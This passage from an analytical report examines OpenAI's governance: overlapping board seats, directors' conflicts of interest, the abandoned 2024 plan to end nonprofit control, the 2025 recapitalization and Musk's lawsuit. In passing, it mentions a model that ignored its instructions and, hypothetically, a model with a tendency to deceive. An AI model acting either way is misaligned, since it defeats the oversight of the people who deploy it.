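That is how a safety process ought to work, and it counts in OpenAI's favor. It is weaker evidence about whether the board can check management, because the committee exists for cases where managers want to release a model and directors think they shouldn't. Here the managers didn't want to release it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since customers would not have welcomed another model that ignored its instructions two months after the Hugging Face incident.

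### Counting the votes

The Foundation's board has eleven members. Nine of them are also voting members of OpenAI Group's board: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez and Vince. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. Everyone on OpenAI Group's board also sits on the Foundation's.

Suppose some directors want three more months of testing before the release of a new model that would bring in a great deal of revenue, and both full boards vote on the question. Assume that everyone attends and that directors who sit on both boards vote the same way on each. If OpenAI Group's directors favor release by five to four, Kolter and Christiano, who vote only at the Foundation, can produce a six-to-five majority against it there. If OpenAI Group's directors favor release by six to three, the Foundation's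 board also favors it, by six to five, even with both of them opposed. Their two votes change the result only when the company's board splits five to four.

The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release without a vote of the full board, which is meant to avoid this problem. But committee members D'Angelo and Nakasone also vote on OpenAI Group's board. If Seligman is still a member, as she was in 2024, three of the committee's five members sit on both boards.

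The duty to consider only the mission on safety and security also gives some protection, because in principle it binds a director equally in both meetings. But someone must first decide whether a question is about safety. A model with a known tendency to deceive is plainly a safety matter, but a military contract or the amount of computing power reserved for testing could be treated as ordinary business, where shareholders' interests count. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it makes this distinction.

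OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The prior board's history gives this argument some support. Those directors were far removed from the business, learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, and misjudged how the staff would react when they fired Altman. Directors who also run the company's board meetings are less likely to be so badly informed.

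But a director can be well informed without a vote at OpenAI Group, as Kolter is through his observer seat. The overlap also means that when the interests of the Foundation and the company conflict, the same nine people represent both. They must take yearly training on their separate duties from OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. It is not known whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

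OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the recapitalization, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment met that deadline with several weeks to spare. But OpenAI had originally planned for a sitting director to give up a vote at OpenAI Group. It added a new person instead, so none of the existing directors had to choose between the two boards.

### Taylor and Sierra

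Taylor's conflict of interest comes from Sierra, his customer-service company. When he promised to recuse himself in February 2024, Sierra had just launched with $110 million from investors. By September 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. OpenAI has also moved closer to Sierra's business. In October 2025 it released AgentKit, a set of tools companies can use to build their own agents, including for customer support.

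Taylor told Robison that he did not regard OpenAI and Sierra as direct competitors, because Sierra makes a product for businesses and isn't trying to build AGI. He added that his work at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations. Both points were fair in early 2024, but the first has become less convincing as OpenAI has sold more to businesses. The investor Reid Hoffman had also set a stricter precedent in 2023, when he left OpenAI's board to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI startups.

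There appears to be no public evidence that Taylor has recused himself over Sierra, or that he took part in a decision he should have sat out. Recusal works well for a single, well-defined decision, such as whether OpenAI should buy one of Sierra's rivals, but badly for the chair's wider job. Sierra buys OpenAI's models, so it gains when they are cheaper or released sooner, and it may lose when OpenAI sells its own agents to the same customers. A chair who withdrew from every discussion of model prices, release dates and business products would miss much of the board's work.

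Not For Private Gain lists Taylor, Altman and four other directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company Quora is a large customer through its Poe service, Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund, and the banks that Vélez and Vince run both buy from OpenAI. If all six had a conflict on the same question, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman could vote on it at OpenAI Group.

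That would be rare, and some of these ties are weak. BNY is an enormous bank, and Vince is unlikely to misjudge a safety question for the sake of its software contract. Still, OpenAI describes every director it lists except Altman as independent. This is true in the sense that none of them works for the company, but a reader might take the word to mean more. OpenAI Group's board decides for itself whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

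### Altman's outside investments

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, but he has investments in some 400 other companies. Musk's lawyers pointed the jury to three that do business with OpenAI: the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* called Altman's stake in Helion significant and reported that he had chaired its board until recently.

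This conflict is more serious because Altman owns no stake in OpenAI. If he held a tenth of a supplier and OpenAI overpaid it by $100 million, his share of the gain would be about $10 million, with no loss on OpenAI shares to offset it. A founder with a large stake in OpenAI would also bear part of the loss.

None of this shows that OpenAI got a bad deal from any of the three. It needs vast amounts of chips and electricity, and a chief executive who has invested widely in technology will often own part of a sensible supplier. The usual remedy is for the executive to disclose the interest and leave the decision to directors who don't share it. But this depends on full disclosure, and Toner said the prior board did not get that about the startup fund.

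OpenAI has not published the records that would show what Altman told Taylor's board about each company, who approved the deals, or whether he stayed out of the discussions. A congressional inquiry began examining Altman's outside interests in 2026, and congressional committees can subpoena such records.

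## Whether the nonprofit kept control when OpenAI changed its structure

For more than four months, Taylor's board planned to give up control of the business it was responsible for overseeing. OpenAI (2024) set out the plan on 27 December 2024 in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC, hire its own leaders and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

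The board's main argument for changing the structure was that OpenAI needed more money. OpenAI had raised $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, and by late 2024 it needed far more than that. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to provide the money but wanted "conventional equity". Under the existing capped-profit arrangement, investors and employees could earn up to a fixed limit, and any profit beyond it would go to the nonprofit.

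This is a good argument for ordinary shares but a weak one for ending the nonprofit's control. OpenAI added that its board could not directly consider investors' interests under the old structure, and that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the subsidiary. But a charity can appoint a company's directors while investors hold ordinary shares, and OpenAI adopted that arrangement ten months later. OpenAI's value has risen a lot since, so the nonprofit's control evidently did not deter investors.

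Some former employees objected at once. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a separate, rich nonprofit would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company".

### Musk's bid

In February 2025 a group led by Musk's company xAI offered $97.4 billion to take over the OpenAI nonprofit, and the board turned it down. Taylor told the court in 2026 that the offer had surprised him. Hairsine reported him saying that it "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", because Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission while a group of for-profit investors sought to buy the charity.

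Taylor had a point, but the bid also exposed a problem with his board's plan. In January, press reports had valued the nonprofit's proposed stake in the new company at about $30 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Musk's group was offering more than three times as much. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had estimated that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion by itself.

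The directors had good reason to refuse Musk's $97.4 billion offer for control of OpenAI, since he was a competitor and a charity does not have to accept the highest offer. But if control was too important to sell to him at that price, it is hard to see why the board was ready to give it to other shareholders for less.

The bid also gave OpenAI a practical reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly as a defense against a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cites this report to argue that such rights can protect the people already in charge as well as the mission.

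### The reversal

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025) that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a note, Taylor wrote that the board made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice was blunter in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), writing that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

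The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to prompt OpenAI's reversal. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent ten days after the reversal, said the petition contained "serious misconceptions."

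Pressure from the attorneys general was probably the main cause, with the takeover bid making the concession easier. Taylor came close to saying so when the change took effect in October. He wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the board had made several changes because of the talks and that OpenAI and the public were "better for them", a gracious admission that the board's first plan had been worse.

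The investors got their ordinary shares. In a letter published with the May announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. He said the profit caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. In September, Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

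The board unanimously approved the final terms, with advice from independent financial advisers, and the recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025. The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group and a warrant, a right to receive more shares later if the share price rises far enough. The table compares the main terms and is based largely on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | Before the change | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
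|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board, directly | The company's own board | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can stop a release on safety grounds |
| Mission and profit | The mission comes first | Directors balance the two | The mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus the warrant |
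| Control of AGI | The nonprofit has the right to govern it | Not mentioned | The nonprofit has no separate right |

### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation's right to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors comes from a special type of share, Class N common stock. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, these shares also mean that OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares. With some exceptions, it needs the same approval to create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

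These rights last only as long as the Foundation keeps the Class N shares, and its board may give them up. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so the people whom the Foundation's control is supposed to check would largely decide whether to give it up.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, but they cannot appoint any. Not For Private Gain found a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, with a limit of one third of the board in any twelve months.

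The other shareholders' power to remove directors is a limited threat to the Foundation's control. When the recapitalization took effect, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the others need about nine in ten of their shares to vote for it to reach two-thirds of all votes. They can't do that without Microsoft. Even if they succeed, the Foundation picks the replacement.

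A more serious loss is that the Foundation now has less control over what the company does, and its power is mainly to choose who runs it. The old nonprofit board could direct the business. The Foundation can still stop an unsafe release through the Safety and Security Committee, but its right to overrule other decisions is much narrower. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example. If OpenAI Group lobbied against a law that the Foundation thought the mission required, the Foundation might have no remedy except to replace the company's directors, most of whom are also Foundation directors.

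The Foundation also lost its special claim on AGI. Microsoft's license used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could keep such a system off the market. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). This is less alarming given Altman's testimony that if OpenAI held back some research for safety reasons, "Microsoft doesn't get that either" (KTVU).

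Taylor was right when he wrote in October 2025 that the nonprofit "remains in control", but it controls less than it did. Not For Private Gain, whose signatories include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, reached a similar judgment. It called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but one that plainly did not advance the charitable mission.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

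OpenAI's board can't withdraw from the agreement with California unless the state consents in writing. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter.

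The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or any serious weakening of the Class N shares. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The agreement doesn't give him a veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court within three weeks. Otherwise, he would have to try to undo it afterward.

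According to the agreement, Bonta relied "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and representations when he accepted that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Jennings had more independent help, since her office hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This goes too far, since the prior board fired the chief executive, and Kolter later testified that the Safety and Security Committee had asked for two models to be delayed. But there is no public sign that the Foundation has ever used its Class N rights against management, so outsiders can only guess how much power those rights give it in practice.

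### Why a large stake is not control

In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). If the Foundation still owned 26%, its stake was worth:

0.26 × $852 billion = about $222 billion

One of OpenAI's lawyers gave the jury a slightly lower figure for the Foundation's assets, "roughly $200 billion." She may have rounded down, or new investors may have reduced the Foundation's percentage since October. A $200 billion stake would be about 23.5% of the company.

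Either sum is enormous for a charity, but it doesn't measure control. Microsoft's stake was worth slightly more than the Foundation's when the recapitalization took effect, yet Microsoft cannot appoint any directors. The Foundation's Class N shares let it choose the whole board, and it would keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary shares and had no stake in the company's profits. Without the Class N shares, it would be just as rich but have roughly the influence of any other large investor.

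New investment reduces the Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI Group but doesn't change its Class N rights. If OpenAI Group sold $100 billion of new shares at the May 2026 price, the company would be worth $952 billion. The Foundation's stake would still be worth $222 billion, but it would shrink from 26% to about 23% of the company. The Foundation would also be slightly less able to protect directors from removal, because its opponents would need about 87% of the other shares instead of 90%.

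A stock market listing would probably matter more. OpenAI was planning one for later in 2026, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to pay for grants, and it would not cancel the Class N rights. But the share price would then change every day. If directors delayed an important model, the Foundation's stake might lose tens of billions of dollars in value that day, which they would find hard to ignore.

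The warrant adds to this pressure because it pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which implies a company worth more than $5 trillion before counting new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed over caution. The concern is reasonable, although the Foundation's 26% stake already gives it that reason.

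### Whether the nonprofit got a fair deal

The board's financial case is that the nonprofit had a small ordinary stake and a claim on profits that might never exist, and now has one of the largest charitable fortunes in the world. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Molo, pointed out that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion from donors in a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed more than 60 years to raise $200 billion.

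But in return, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profit above the caps. If OpenAI made $1 trillion beyond them, the nonprofit would have received all of it under the old terms, whereas a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion, plus whatever the warrant added. The new terms are far better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but may be far worse if it succeeds on the scale its founders imagined, which is the case the caps were meant for.

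In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and he compares the final deal to talking a mugger down to half your money. He may be right about the size of the nonprofit's loss, but outsiders can't check it because, as *Not For Private Gain* notes, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant.

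Schizer, the nonprofit-law expert Musk hired, made a narrower argument in court. He testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value to others in two transactions without adequately evaluating what it received, Piedmont Exedra reported. The transactions were Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 recapitalization, and only the second took place while Taylor was chair. Schizer based his opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his conclusions depended on Molo proving those facts.

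One of Microsoft's lawyers asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. He replied that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had done its job. That is the right answer for a charity's lawyer to give, since a trustee who sells a building for half its value has failed even if the charity can still pay its bills.

OpenAI called three experts to answer Schizer. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had sometimes offered opinions without quantitative analysis, according to The Mendocino Voice. He also told the jury that the nonprofit had turned $60 million into $200 billion. Daniel Hemel, also a law professor, found that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has. Louis Dudney,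 a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the mission. How OpenAI spent the donations has little bearing on whether the later deals were fair.

Coates's complaint about numbers is a good one, because Schizer needed a valuation to show that the nonprofit had lost out, though he could criticize the board's process without one. Hemel showed that OpenAI's structure is less strange than it looks by pointing to a trust that runs a school and owns the much larger Hershey chocolate company. The comparison is limited because the trust, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, isn't expected to keep dangerous products off the market for the sake of humanity.

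Neither side proved its case on price. The board used independent advisers in 2025, which partly addresses Schizer's complaint about process. Publishing the advisers' valuation, the caps and the warrant terms would address it much better.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk sued in 2024. By the trial, he was claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donations for their intended purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion and asked the court to unwind past transactions where necessary.

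The jury heard little about how the recapitalization came about. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the evidence because the change came after Musk sued, and she blocked most questions to Taylor and Nadella about the attorneys general's role, Courthouse News reported. Taylor could explain that the recapitalization had given the Foundation more money for its work, but the jury never heard a proper examination of why his board had first planned to give up control and then changed its mind.

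On 18 May 2026 the jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations, according to The Decoder (2026).

Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict did not clear OpenAI of betraying the charity. It has even less bearing on the recapitalization, which happened more than a year after he first sued. His case was also about what OpenAI owed him as an early donor of $38 million, so even if he had sued in time and lost on every point, the nonprofit might still have got a poor price in 2025.

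Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal appears to be public yet. If he persuaded the appeals court that he had sued in time, the case would probably return to Gonzalez Rogers for a decision on the allegations.

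The attorneys general are better placed than Musk to challenge the recapitalization itself. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and omitted nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had misled his office about the value of what the nonprofit gave up, he could go to court.
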